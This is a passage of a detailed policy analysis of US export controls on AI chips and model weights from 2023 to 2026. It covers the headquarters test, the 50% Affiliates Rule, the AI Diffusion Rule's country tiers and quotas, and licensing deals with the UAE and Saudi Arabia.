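Suppose, though, that the founders work in Shenzhen with most of the senior staff, and the Singapore office consists of an accountant and a mailbox. The company is still Singaporean under an incorporation test, but it is probably Chinese under the ordinary meaning of headquarters, and the exporter should treat it as Chinese. A similar difficulty arises if the founders hold their shares through a company in the British Virgin Islands. That company would be the ultimate parent, but it may have no office anywhere, and BIS did not explain how to find the headquarters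 of such a company.

The test is harder to apply to a company that has moved its headquarters out of China. It looks at the facts at the time of each export, reexport or transfer, and BIS set no waiting period after a move. If the chief executive, the board and the main management functions are now in Singapore, and the company has no Chinese parent, the exporter does not need a licence on this ground. If the company has only registered a new holding company in Singapore and its managers are still in Beijing, the answer depends on the meaning of "headquartered", which the rule does not define. Most of the dispute is about moves between these two cases, such as one where the chief executive has left but the research staff remain in China.

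An exporter delivering servers over a year should therefore repeat the check before each shipment. If a Chinese group buys a Singapore operator that already has its chips, the chips stay with the same company for the same use. The purchase may not count as an in-country transfer, in which case the test would not apply until the operator's next order.

In the fourth case, a Malaysian company owns 70% of a joint venture and a Chinese company owns 30%. The Malaysian company is the parent in any ordinary sense, and the joint venture is headquartered in Malaysia, so a licence is probably not needed. However, the US-China Business Council warned that the wording could cover companies with minority Chinese ownership, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024).

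A minority owner can sometimes control a company. A Chinese company with a 40% stake may be the parent in substance if hundreds of small investors hold the rest, or if it can appoint most of the directors. In a 50–50 venture, neither owner can act alone, and it is unclear from the text whether there are two ultimate parents or none. The exporter also has to ask who will receive the servers. If the joint venture intends to pass them to its Chinese shareholder, they are destined for a Chinese company whatever its stake.

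### The 50% Affiliates Rule

A numerical threshold would settle some of these questions. BIS adopted one in September 2025 in its Affiliates Rule, which covered a different set of companies, those that were unlisted but had owners on restricted lists. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), a company automatically came under Entity List restrictions if listed entities owned at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together.

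If two listed companies owned 30% and 25% of a joint venture, the rule covered it, because their shares added up to 55%. The rule also applied down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owned half of a second company, which owned half of a third, the rule covered the third even though the listed company's indirect interest in it was a quarter.

The rule also applied to owners on other lists. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025) counted more than 3,000 parties on the Entity List, 400 on the list of military end users and more than 13,000 on the relevant sanctions list. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* explains that an affiliate of an Entity List company faced the same restrictions as its owner. Those restrictions can cover ordinary goods, whereas the October 2023 test applied to advanced computing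 items.

The two rules overlap only in part:

| Customer in Malaysia | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule, when in force |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned by an unlisted Chinese group | Covered | Not covered |
| Wholly owned by a listed Chinese company | Covered | Covered |
| Half owned by a listed Chinese company, half by a Malaysian one | Disputed | Covered |
| Wholly owned by a listed German company with no Chinese parent | Not covered | Covered |
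| 30% owned by an unlisted Chinese company, 70% by a Malaysian one | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The first row matters most for cloud computing because the headquarters test stopped the subsidiaries of a group such as ByteDance, which is not on a US restricted-party list, from buying chips, and the Affiliates Rule would not have done so.

The 50% threshold is clearer than "ultimate parent", but exporters still need ownership figures that private companies may not publish. When those figures were missing, BIS required a licence applicant to name the listed owner, describe the inquiries it had made and explain why it could not establish the percentage, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*.

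The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it, effective 10 November 2025, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains that, in exchange, China suspended the rare-earth export controls and related measures it had announced that October. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, and BIS had already amended the regulations so that the rule would return automatically the next day.

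BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on the day the suspension was due to end, extended it to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason and had not considered the public comments on the original rule. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the decision with the trade truce, which is very likely right, since China made a matching move. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that on 9 November China's commerce ministry extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities, also for two months, and attributed this to trade talks with the United States.

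In early December 2026 the Affiliates Rule was still suspended and the headquarters test was still in force. Exporters had been unsure for a year whether the test still applied, until BIS confirmed that it did in guidance of 31 May 2026.

### Whether headquarters is a good proxy

Companies objected that the location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to who runs it. The computer maker Lenovo, which has head offices in both China and the United States, told BIS that the test was difficult to apply to such companies. It wanted BIS to exempt a company from some of the controls if no entity headquartered in a restricted country directed its day-to-day operations, even if its ultimate parent was in one.

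The description of modern companies is fair, but the exemption would not address BIS's concern. A parent that normally leaves a subsidiary alone can still replace its managers and tell the new ones to train a model for the group. The stronger complaint is that the rule burdens every subsidiary as if this were likely. A Chinese-owned medical imaging company in Germany would need a licence for chips that its German competitor could buy without one. The Semiconductor Industry Association added that other governments had no comparable end-user controls, so foreign suppliers could take the business.

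The US-China Business Council objected that companies would spend heavily on checks that were unlikely to catch restricted entities. It asked BIS to maintain an up-to-date list of companies that met the test, for exporters to load into their screening software. Such a list would help honest sellers screen well-known corporate groups, but it would be much less useful for screening newly formed companies, which are the most likely to be hiding their owners.

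CSET was more favourable. It called the approach novel and thought it might need adjusting, but expected it to stop Chinese companies from getting controlled chips "at scale" through Chinese-headquartered cloud providers abroad, Export Compliance Daily reported. CSET made this forecast within months of the rule taking effect and qualified it with "on the surface". The reasoning is good for large companies, however, because their headquarters are easy to identify. A cloud provider of Alibaba's size has public accounts and sells under its own name, and moving its real management to Singapore to buy chips would be slow and expensive.

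The argument is weaker for small and private companies. Registering a company in Singapore is cheap, and a front company needs to deceive its supplier only until the servers arrive. Suppliers, lenders and landlords have more reason to ask who is behind the buyer when an order is large, so a front company should find it harder to acquire a cluster of tens of thousands of chips.

Neither side fully acknowledged the trade-off in defining headquarters. Place of incorporation is the quickest to check but also the easiest to change. The place where managers actually run the company is harder to fake, but a seller may need weeks to establish it. The objection that headquarters is easy to change therefore applies most strongly to the industry association's own proposal.

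A Chinese company could also rent chips from an operator with no Chinese parent, which was simpler than disguising its headquarters. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS did not apply the same wording to such an operator's customers until November 2026.

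## 2024 to January 2025: approved operators and three tiers of countries

After October 2023, BIS controlled who could buy AI chips but had few ways to learn what happened in the data centres that received them, including who rented the machines.

BIS's next two rules focused on data-centre operators. In autumn 2024 it offered to approve operators in advance. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for data-centre AI chips almost everywhere, sorted countries into three tiers and limited how much computing power most of them could receive. BIS never enforced the second rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS repealed most of the rule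 in November 2026, according to the firm's later alert on the remote access rule.

### The Data Center Validated End User programme

BIS already had a programme for "validated end users" (VEUs), companies in China and India that could receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. It announced a version for data centres on 30 September 2024 in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), and this version took effect two days later.

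An operator could apply if its data centre was in a country where AI chips needed a licence, unless the country was in D:5. In practice the programme was for places such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. An operator in Malaysia had little to gain, since its suppliers could usually ship without a licence. As worded, the rule made even data centres in Macau eligible, because Macau is not in D:5 and BIS did not exclude it separately. BIS corrected this in January 2025.

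Applicants for the older programme already had to describe their ownership and corporate structure. BIS asked data-centre operators for much more:

- Current and potential customers, unless the law prevented the operator from naming them.
- Any business or corporate links with parties on US restricted lists.
- Physical security at each site, and the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to the systems.
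- A cybersecurity plan, including how the operator identified its cloud tenants and monitored their activity.
- The amount of computing power that each intended use required.
- Network design, service providers and steps to keep prohibited equipment out of the supply chain.

A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments reviewed each application. It also considered the operator's record on export controls, its relationships with American and foreign companies, and its willingness to accept inspections by US officials.

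The committee also considered the host country's export controls and whether its government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. To give these assurances, an interested operator's national government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments. A well-run company could therefore fail to win approval because its government would not negotiate. BIS did not say which government's assurances it needed when an operator from one country built a data centre in another.

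Successful applicants received a letter listing the items they could import and the conditions attached. BIS's examples of conditions included a promise not to provide computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". This was consistent with BIS's 2009 opinion on rented computing, because the operator accepted a limit on its rental business in return for easier access to chips. BIS could withdraw the approval if the operator broke its promise.

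Approved operators also had to report twice a year on their chips, their customers and what each customer did with the computing power. An ordinary chip seller does not have this much information about a data centre after delivery. But the reports came from the operators themselves, and a customer using a front company could deceive even an honest operator. On-site reviews were more useful for finding missing chips than for identifying customers behind front companies.

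The programme was small. BIS expected about ten applications.

### A licence requirement for the whole world

The AI Diffusion Rule was far larger. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule took effect that day, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and operators had until January 2026 to meet some of the security standards.

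BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) began by requiring a licence to send chips in the stricter class, 3A090.a, or computers containing them, to any destination in the world. Until then, an H100 had needed no licence for Germany or Malaysia unless the buyer failed the headquarters test or another check on users and uses. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to match, so US law covered a chip made in Taiwan wherever it was going. The weaker chips in 3A090.b stayed under the 2023 rules.

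Because the new worldwide requirement covered every sale of an H100, BIS also rewrote the 2023 headquarters provision so that the only processors it listed were those in the weaker class. Chinese-owned buyers of H100s would still have faced a presumption of denial, but under the worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, the legal basis for controlling these sales became hard to identify, which probably explains why exporters were unsure for a year whether the headquarters test still applied.

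BIS then made exceptions for most ordinary trade. A new one covered manufacturing, development and warehousing, so that server makers could keep their supply chains running. BIS also extended the exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which already applied to some destinations, to nearly the whole world. With these exceptions in place, BIS expected only about 800 extra submissions from exporters.

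### The three tiers

The rule does not use the word "tier", but it treats countries in three ways.

The first tier contained the United States and 18 partners. Six were outside Europe: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The other 12 were the United Kingdom, Norway and ten European Union members: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. BIS gave two criteria for partners: the government had measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests it shared with the United States.

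The third tier was D:5 and Macau. Here BIS left its strict rules as they were.

Every other country was in the second tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts their number at about 120. They included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Vietnam and Kazakhstan were also in this tier, although both are in D:1, the list of national security concerns. BIS did not give country-by-country reasons for leaving them out of the first tier.

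The tiers did not follow the older Country Groups. India and Poland, as A:5 countries, and Singapore and Israel, as A:6 countries, had been exempt from the 2023 destination control but now faced quotas.

### How an operator's headquarters decided its options

Location was only half of the test. BIS also looked at where the operator or its ultimate parent had its headquarters, using the same wording as in 2023 but now sorting companies from every country. For a large order of H100s, the main routes were these:

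| Headquarters of operator and ultimate parent | Data centre in Germany | Data centre in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No licence, once the operator had signed a certificate | Universal authorisation, national authorisation or licence |
| Singapore | National authorisation or licence | National authorisation or licence, subject to quotas |
| China | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |

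The Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception applied only if both the data centre and the operator's headquarters were in the first tier. The operator had to promise in a certificate not to pass the chips to anyone outside the tier, and to accept a limit on renting them out. The supplier had to send the certificate to BIS only if the operator's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

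The rule was unclear about ordinary licences when the data centre's location and the operator's headquarters were in different tiers. One paragraph gave a presumption of approval to any company headquartered in the first tier and to any shipment going there. The next applied quotas to destinations and companies outside that tier. An American company building in Malaysia came under both paragraphs, as did a Singaporean company building in Germany. The rule's introduction applied the quotas by headquarters, which would have favoured the American company, but BIS never settled the point.

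### The universal authorisation

BIS split the data-centre VEU programme into two authorisations. The universal authorisation was for companies headquartered in first-tier countries. With a single approval, such a company could build data centres anywhere except Macau and the countries in group D:5, provided it gave BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site.

In exchange, BIS limited where the company could put its computing power. It counted the TPP of all 3A090.a-class chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, and applied three limits:

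- No more than 25% of the total could be outside the first tier.
- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside the first tier.
- If the company was headquartered in the United States, no more than 50% could be outside the United States.

Take an American operator that owns 1 billion TPP, equal to about 63,000 H100s:

| Location | Limit | TPP | H100s, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | 500 million | 31,600 |
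| All second-tier countries together | At most 25% | 250 million | 15,800 |
| Any one second-tier country | At most 7% | 70 million | 4,400 |

The operator would need sites in at least four second-tier countries to use its full 25%, because three countries at 7% each come to only 21%. If it used the full 25%, it could put at most another 250 million TPP in partner countries such as Japan or the United Kingdom without breaking the 50% limit.

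Suppose an operator has reached its limit of 70 million TPP in Malaysia and wants 100 million there. To stay within the 7% limit, it would need to own about 1.43 billion TPP in total. It would therefore have to add the equivalent of roughly 25,000 H100s in other countries to add 1,900 in Malaysia. BIS also tied foreign growth to domestic growth, so at least 714 million TPP would have to be in the United States.

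A German company with the same 1 billion TPP faced the 25% and 7% limits but did not have to keep a minimum share in Germany, so it could have put most of its chips in the United States.

### National authorisations and country quotas

Each national authorisation approved one company for one country, so an operator that wanted to build in three countries needed three. It was the only VEU status open to companies headquartered in second-tier countries, such as Malaysian or Emirati operators. First-tier companies could also apply, "with certain limitations" that BIS did not specify.

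The limit here was an absolute amount that rose over time. These are some of the steps:

| Period | Limit per company in each country, TPP | H100s, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The amounts are cumulative, so a company with 40,000 H100s in early 2025 could have added 60,000 by the end of the year. The last row matches Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which puts the maximum at 320,000 graphics processors. BIS chose the amounts to keep each company's cluster about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

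For a smaller American operator, the national authorisation could set a much higher limit than the universal one. The company in the example could install 70 million TPP in Malaysia under its universal authorisation. A Malaysian competitor with a national authorisation could have installed nine times as much in the first quarter of 2025. The 7% limit was higher than that only for companies that owned over 9 billion TPP, or about 570,000 H100s.

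Operators without VEU status could apply for ordinary licences, which counted towards a quota for the whole country. BIS set the quota at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and it was the same for India as for Malta. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its quota, then deny further applications. It required a firm purchase order with each application, which made it harder for a company to reserve part of the quota for chips it might never buy.

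A government could raise its quota by up to 100% by giving the United States security assurances. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) still listed no countries that had done so in late February 2025. The empty list is weak evidence about governments' willingness, since the rule was six weeks old and the administration that wrote it had left office.

The 790 million quota covered only chips that a country received through ordinary licences. Chips under a national authorisation did not count towards it, and BIS set no limit on the number of authorised companies in a country. Total AI computing in Malaysia or India could therefore exceed the quota, but an operator with larger plans had to go through BIS's vetting.

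On Nvidia's figures, a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the 36,000 B200s in ByteDance's later plan with Aolani Cloud would total roughly 1.3 billion, well above Malaysia's three-year quota. Had the rule been in force in early 2026, Aolani could have fitted the cluster within the 1.9 billion that a national authorisation would then have allowed, but it would have had to give BIS a customer list that included ByteDance.

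### Small orders

Another exception, Low Processing Performance, let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, enough for a university or a company running its own AI services but far fewer than a frontier training cluster uses. Buyers could use the exception unless they were located in Macau or a D:5 country, or had their headquarters or ultimate parent there.

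As safeguards, BIS required the supplier to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, roughly 200 H100s. The limit applied to the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a group could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. A smuggler could still set up ten companies with no visible common owner and order 1,700 chips for each. BIS could have compared the notices and certificates, but it would have had to spot the pattern itself.

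### Security conditions

BIS also published the standards that VEUs had to meet, which in 2024 it had left to be set in individual letters. Operators had to follow the FedRAMP High security controls, which the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and have an outside assessor certify their compliance each year.

The physical security rules barred windows in the server areas. Each site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The operator also had to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips" and to detect tampering.

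Operators had to vet staff with unescorted access. BIS told them to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau, or for a party on certain restricted lists. They could hire former employees of ordinary Chinese companies after extra checks. A Malaysian operator whose engineers had trained at Huawei, which is on the Entity List, would have had to replace them or keep them away from the machines.

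The operator also had to end its dependence on advanced AI chips and networking equipment from companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, and report nearly all Chinese investment in its business. BIS used these conditions on access to Nvidia's chips to push Chinese suppliers out of foreign data centres.

Applicants for a national authorisation had to show they could prove the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested using "ping times" to nearby secure servers as evidence. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds to a trusted server within one millisecond cannot be more than about 100 kilometres away. A slow response is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the network may have caused the delay.

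### Limits on renting

The main limit on renting applied to training the most powerful models. A VEU needed BIS's permission to train a closed model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a site outside the first tier, or to rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside that tier. First-tier companies that used the certificate accepted a similar limit on their customers.

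If an H100 runs at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100 days on about 29,000 H100s.

The limit covered Polish and Indian customers as well as Chinese ones, but it was narrow. BIS expressly allowed operators to rent out chips for running finished models and to offer access to models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. VEUs could not support military or intelligence bodies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, but the published conditions did not stop an ordinary Chinese company from renting chips to train a model below the threshold.

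BIS could add conditions to a national authorisation, but it had promised not to impose requirements beyond the published list on an initial applicant for a universal one. An American cloud company with universal status could therefore have kept many of its Chinese customers, even though in 2023 BIS had named Chinese companies' access to foreign computing power as a concern.

### The control on model weights

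A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. BIS created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and required a licence to send them anywhere in the world.

The controls on model weights also depended on where a company was headquartered. Companies based in the first tier could use an exception to store weights in their own secure facilities in any country outside D:5 and Macau. An American developer could have run its best model from its own data centre in Saudi Arabia, while a Saudi company seeking the same weights would have faced a presumption of denial.

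BIS exempted models whose weights the developer had published, and closed models that were no more capable than the best published one. It said that restricting something freely available elsewhere would be ineffective. If a Chinese laboratory, for example, had published a stronger model, the exemption would have expanded to cover closed models of equal ability.

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over the weights of models trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR. A French company that trained a large closed model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed US permission, or an exception, to send the weights to its customers in Brazil.

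The weights control also let BIS indirectly regulate cloud computing inside the United States. BIS kept its 2009 view that the customer, not the provider, exports the results. But it added a red flag for providers that helped train a 4E091 model for a company headquartered outside the first tier or for that company's American subsidiary. The customer might send the finished weights to its parent without a licence, and the provider could then be liable for aiding and abetting the violation. BIS expected the provider to ask what the customer planned to do.

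For stored weights, BIS required operators to limit how fast data could leave. Any connection through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less had to be a narrow, closely reviewed interface. If a model's weights filled one terabyte, this rule would cover any connection able to send more than about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet line.

### Reasons for controlling location

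BIS's most vivid concern was the theft of model weights. A thief can copy them and send them around the world at once, and the government cannot recall them. BIS saw some risk even with an approved operator in an allied country. The risk of theft is a good argument for strict security but a weaker one for quotas. Hackers can attack a server in Texas from abroad, and a well-guarded site in Warsaw may be safer than a poorly guarded one in Paris. Location matters more for theft by insiders and intruders, who need to work at the site or get near the machines.

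BIS's second reason was chip diversion. It again cited reports that Chinese companies used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in uncontrolled countries. The headquarters test already covered those purchases, so the reports did not by themselves justify requiring a licence for buyers such as a Portuguese telecoms company. A better argument is that sellers often fail to identify Chinese ownership, and a worldwide requirement would give officials the name of each large buyer before delivery. BIS did not estimate how many diverted chips it expected to catch this way.

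A host government also has power over anything built on its territory, because it controls the police, the courts, the permits and often the electricity supply. It could seize the chips, force staff to hand over weights or threaten to close a site in a dispute with Washington. BIS did not develop this argument at length, but it best explains the procedures against seizure, the assurances between governments, and BIS's right to revoke authorisations if either government ended the arrangement. The 7% limit also meant that no single second-tier government could control much of an American company's computing power.

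A government that seized a data centre would probably lose access to replacement parts, software support and future chips. This would deter most governments most of the time, but it would be less likely to deter one that needed the machines for a single urgent purpose or expected the United States to cut it off anyway.

BIS's last reason was to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries. It said that American leadership in AI was itself a security interest, and that holding the newest models back from general distribution would give governments time to understand their risks. The country quota still allowed large training runs, since 50,000 H100s in one cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. BIS was relying on the computing power needed for frontier models to keep rising, so that a country at its limit could train last year's models but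 not the newest ones.

BIS also accepted that American companies might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead, for example to serve foreign customers well. It therefore set percentages for them instead of banning foreign building, but gave no calculation to justify the figures of 25%, 7% and 50%.

### Objections to the tiers and quotas

Oracle, a large cloud provider, objected before BIS published the rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president, wrote in early January 2025 that it would shrink the world market for American chip companies and give much of it to Chinese competitors. Nvidia's Ned Finkle argued similarly on the day of the announcement. He also complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret and that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers.

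The complaint about gaming was weak because BIS had widened the exception for chips not meant for data centres, so a shop in Warsaw could have kept receiving powerful graphics cards without applying for a licence. The complaint about secrecy was fairer because BIS imposed a worldwide requirement without publishing a proposal first, although it allowed four months for comments before companies had to comply. BIS (2025) had recorded 67 public comments by mid-May.

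Whether China would have taken the market depended mainly on how many chips it could make. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, who defended much of the framework, argued in January 2025 that Chinese companies could not export advanced AI chips in large numbers, because controls on manufacturing equipment limited their output and buyers in China wanted what they could produce. His argument is convincing for the first year or two. The critics had a stronger case over a longer period, because a country that expects an American quota has a reason to help a Chinese supplier improve.

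In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the requirement that operators keep chips in secure and trusted data centres, but opposed limits on how many they could install in second-tier countries. He argued that customers there would doubt that an American company could keep supplying them and would look for other suppliers.

Smith's position is hard to fault if the danger is theft or smuggling. A Microsoft data centre in Poland with the same guards, staff checks and software as one in Germany should be about as safe, and BIS would have inspected both. But better security does not help much against the host government itself. Limiting the amount at stake is a reasonable precaution against that danger, though it is easier to defend for a country with poor relations with Washington than for a NATO member.

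The European Commission objected on 13 January. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier and the rest were in the second. In a joint statement, Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. The split also divided the single market. A German cloud company could have installed as many H100s as it liked in Dresden, but any it installed across the border in Wrocław would have counted towards its 7% limit for Poland.

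BIS published no comparison of enforcement that would explain why Spain was in the first tier and Portugal was not. All EU member states apply the same regulation on dual-use exports, but BIS could have argued that some enforce it less strictly, and that a buyer in one of those states could be a risk because goods move between member states without customs checks. However, free movement would also let a smuggler buy servers in a first-tier member state and drive them across the border.

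Poland and Switzerland both brought up their classification with Washington. The lower status was a problem for governments in their position whatever the size of the quota, because an investor choosing between Munich and Zurich would see that a site in Munich needed a certificate, while one in Zurich needed a licence or a lengthy approval.

The quotas would probably not have affected most countries for years. Few of the 120 were likely to buy 50,000 H100s outside approved data centres by the end of 2027, and buyers of up to 1,700 a year needed no licence. The limits mattered most in a few places with very large data-centre plans, especially in the Gulf and South-East Asia. The economic damage therefore looks smaller than Oracle and Nvidia suggested, but it is also unclear why BIS needed to put the other hundred or so countries under quotas.

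The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule in comments to BIS in April 2025, but asked for changes. It wanted BIS to lower the threshold for small orders, which it thought smugglers could exploit, and to let second-tier countries with strong data-centre security obtain more chips through agreements between governments. Anthropic develops closed models and trains them mainly in the United States, so it had less to lose from the quotas than a company selling chips or cloud services worldwide.

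The quotas ran only to 2027, which also made data centres harder to plan. BIS said it would review later amounts every year, but an operator might need a decade to recover the cost of a site. The change of administration added to the uncertainty. At the end of January, Gibson Dunn advised companies in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) to start preparing, because the firm expected the policy reasons behind the rule to matter to Trump administration officials too.

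## May 2025 to October 2026: tiers unenforced, deals with individual countries

BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in a press release on 13 May 2025. The release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), gives two main reasons: the new requirements would have held back American innovation and burdened companies, and the tiers would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to rescind it formally by regulation and to issue a replacement at some later date.

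The diplomatic reason matched the complaints from the European Commission, Poland and Switzerland. BIS did not explain how it would now protect model weights from theft, which had been one of its main reasons for controlling location four months earlier. It did address smuggling, publishing advice the same day on how American companies could guard their supply chains against diversion.

### A rule in force but not enforced

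A press release cannot amend the Code of Federal Regulations, so the text of the AI Diffusion Rule stayed there for another eighteen months, until BIS repealed most of it in November 2026. During that time, the Code still contained a worldwide licence requirement that covered sending an H100 to Berlin, but BIS had promised not to enforce it.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of the GAO before it can take effect. Congress can then use a special procedure to reject it.

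GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, rejects most of the Commerce Department's case. The department had argued that it was only starting to rescind the rule, and that telling the public how it would use its enforcement staff was not a final decision. GAO agreed about rescission, since Commerce had not yet taken any of the steps needed to repeal the rule. It disagreed about enforcement because Kessler's instruction covered every company, no further step was due to follow it, and it suspended the rule's licensing and reporting duties.

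The GAO contrasted this with a year of leniency that the Education Department had given student borrowers. Borrowers who missed payments escaped the usual penalties, but they still owed the money and interest kept accruing. Commerce was acting as if exporters' obligations no longer existed. It had also told the GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it hard to argue that non-enforcement was an internal matter.

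The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that nothing had validly excused companies from complying. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected little practical effect because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, and BIS did keep its policy. But companies that shipped without licences were relying on BIS's statement that it would not enforce the rule, which protected them less than a repeal would have. A later administration could have tried to penalise them, although it would have had trouble justifying a penalty for following the agency's own announcement.

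BIS planned to repeal the rule by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), but the repeal came seven weeks late.

### Licences as bargaining power

For most countries, BIS went back to the country list of October 2023 rather than replacing the tiers. Poland, India and Malaysia could again receive H100s without a licence or a quota, as long as the buyer passed the checks on users and uses.

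Exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still needed licences because both countries were in D:4, the list of missile concerns. Both also wanted to build very large data centres, so the American government could bargain with them over the terms of each approval. It did not have this leverage over Malaysia, because exports there usually did not need a licence.

The first of these deals was with the United Arab Emirates. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025) described a preliminary agreement under which the country could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, from 2025 until at least 2027 and perhaps until 2030. One-fifth would go to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the other 400,000 to American companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle, that might build data centres in the Emirates.

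These numbers were far above the limits that BIS had just dropped. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) put G42's possible purchases over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. Under a national authorisation, G42 could have had at most 320,000 in the Emirates in 2027. The American companies would get 1.2 million chips in three years. They would have needed about 17 million similar chips worldwide to place that many in one second-tier country under the 7% limit.

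On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced the site for much of this hardware. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of capacity, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate its data centres. The computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) "and approved cloud service providers". The Emirates promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments would work together to check customers.

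The announcement does not explain how a provider could win approval or which customers it would have to refuse. The most concrete safeguard was the nationality of the operators. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). BIS had also favoured American operators in the universal authorisation of January 2025, but combined that preference with published security standards and limits on each country.

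### Approvals for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The first licences under the Emirati agreement, reported in October 2025, included no chips for G42, according to The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025). On 19 November, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, could each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. That was about a third of G42's yearly share under the May plan.

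Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The statement does not list them, and BIS was still discussing them with the companies when Commerce announced the approvals. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the decision as a regulatory precedent for American dealings with other countries over AI.

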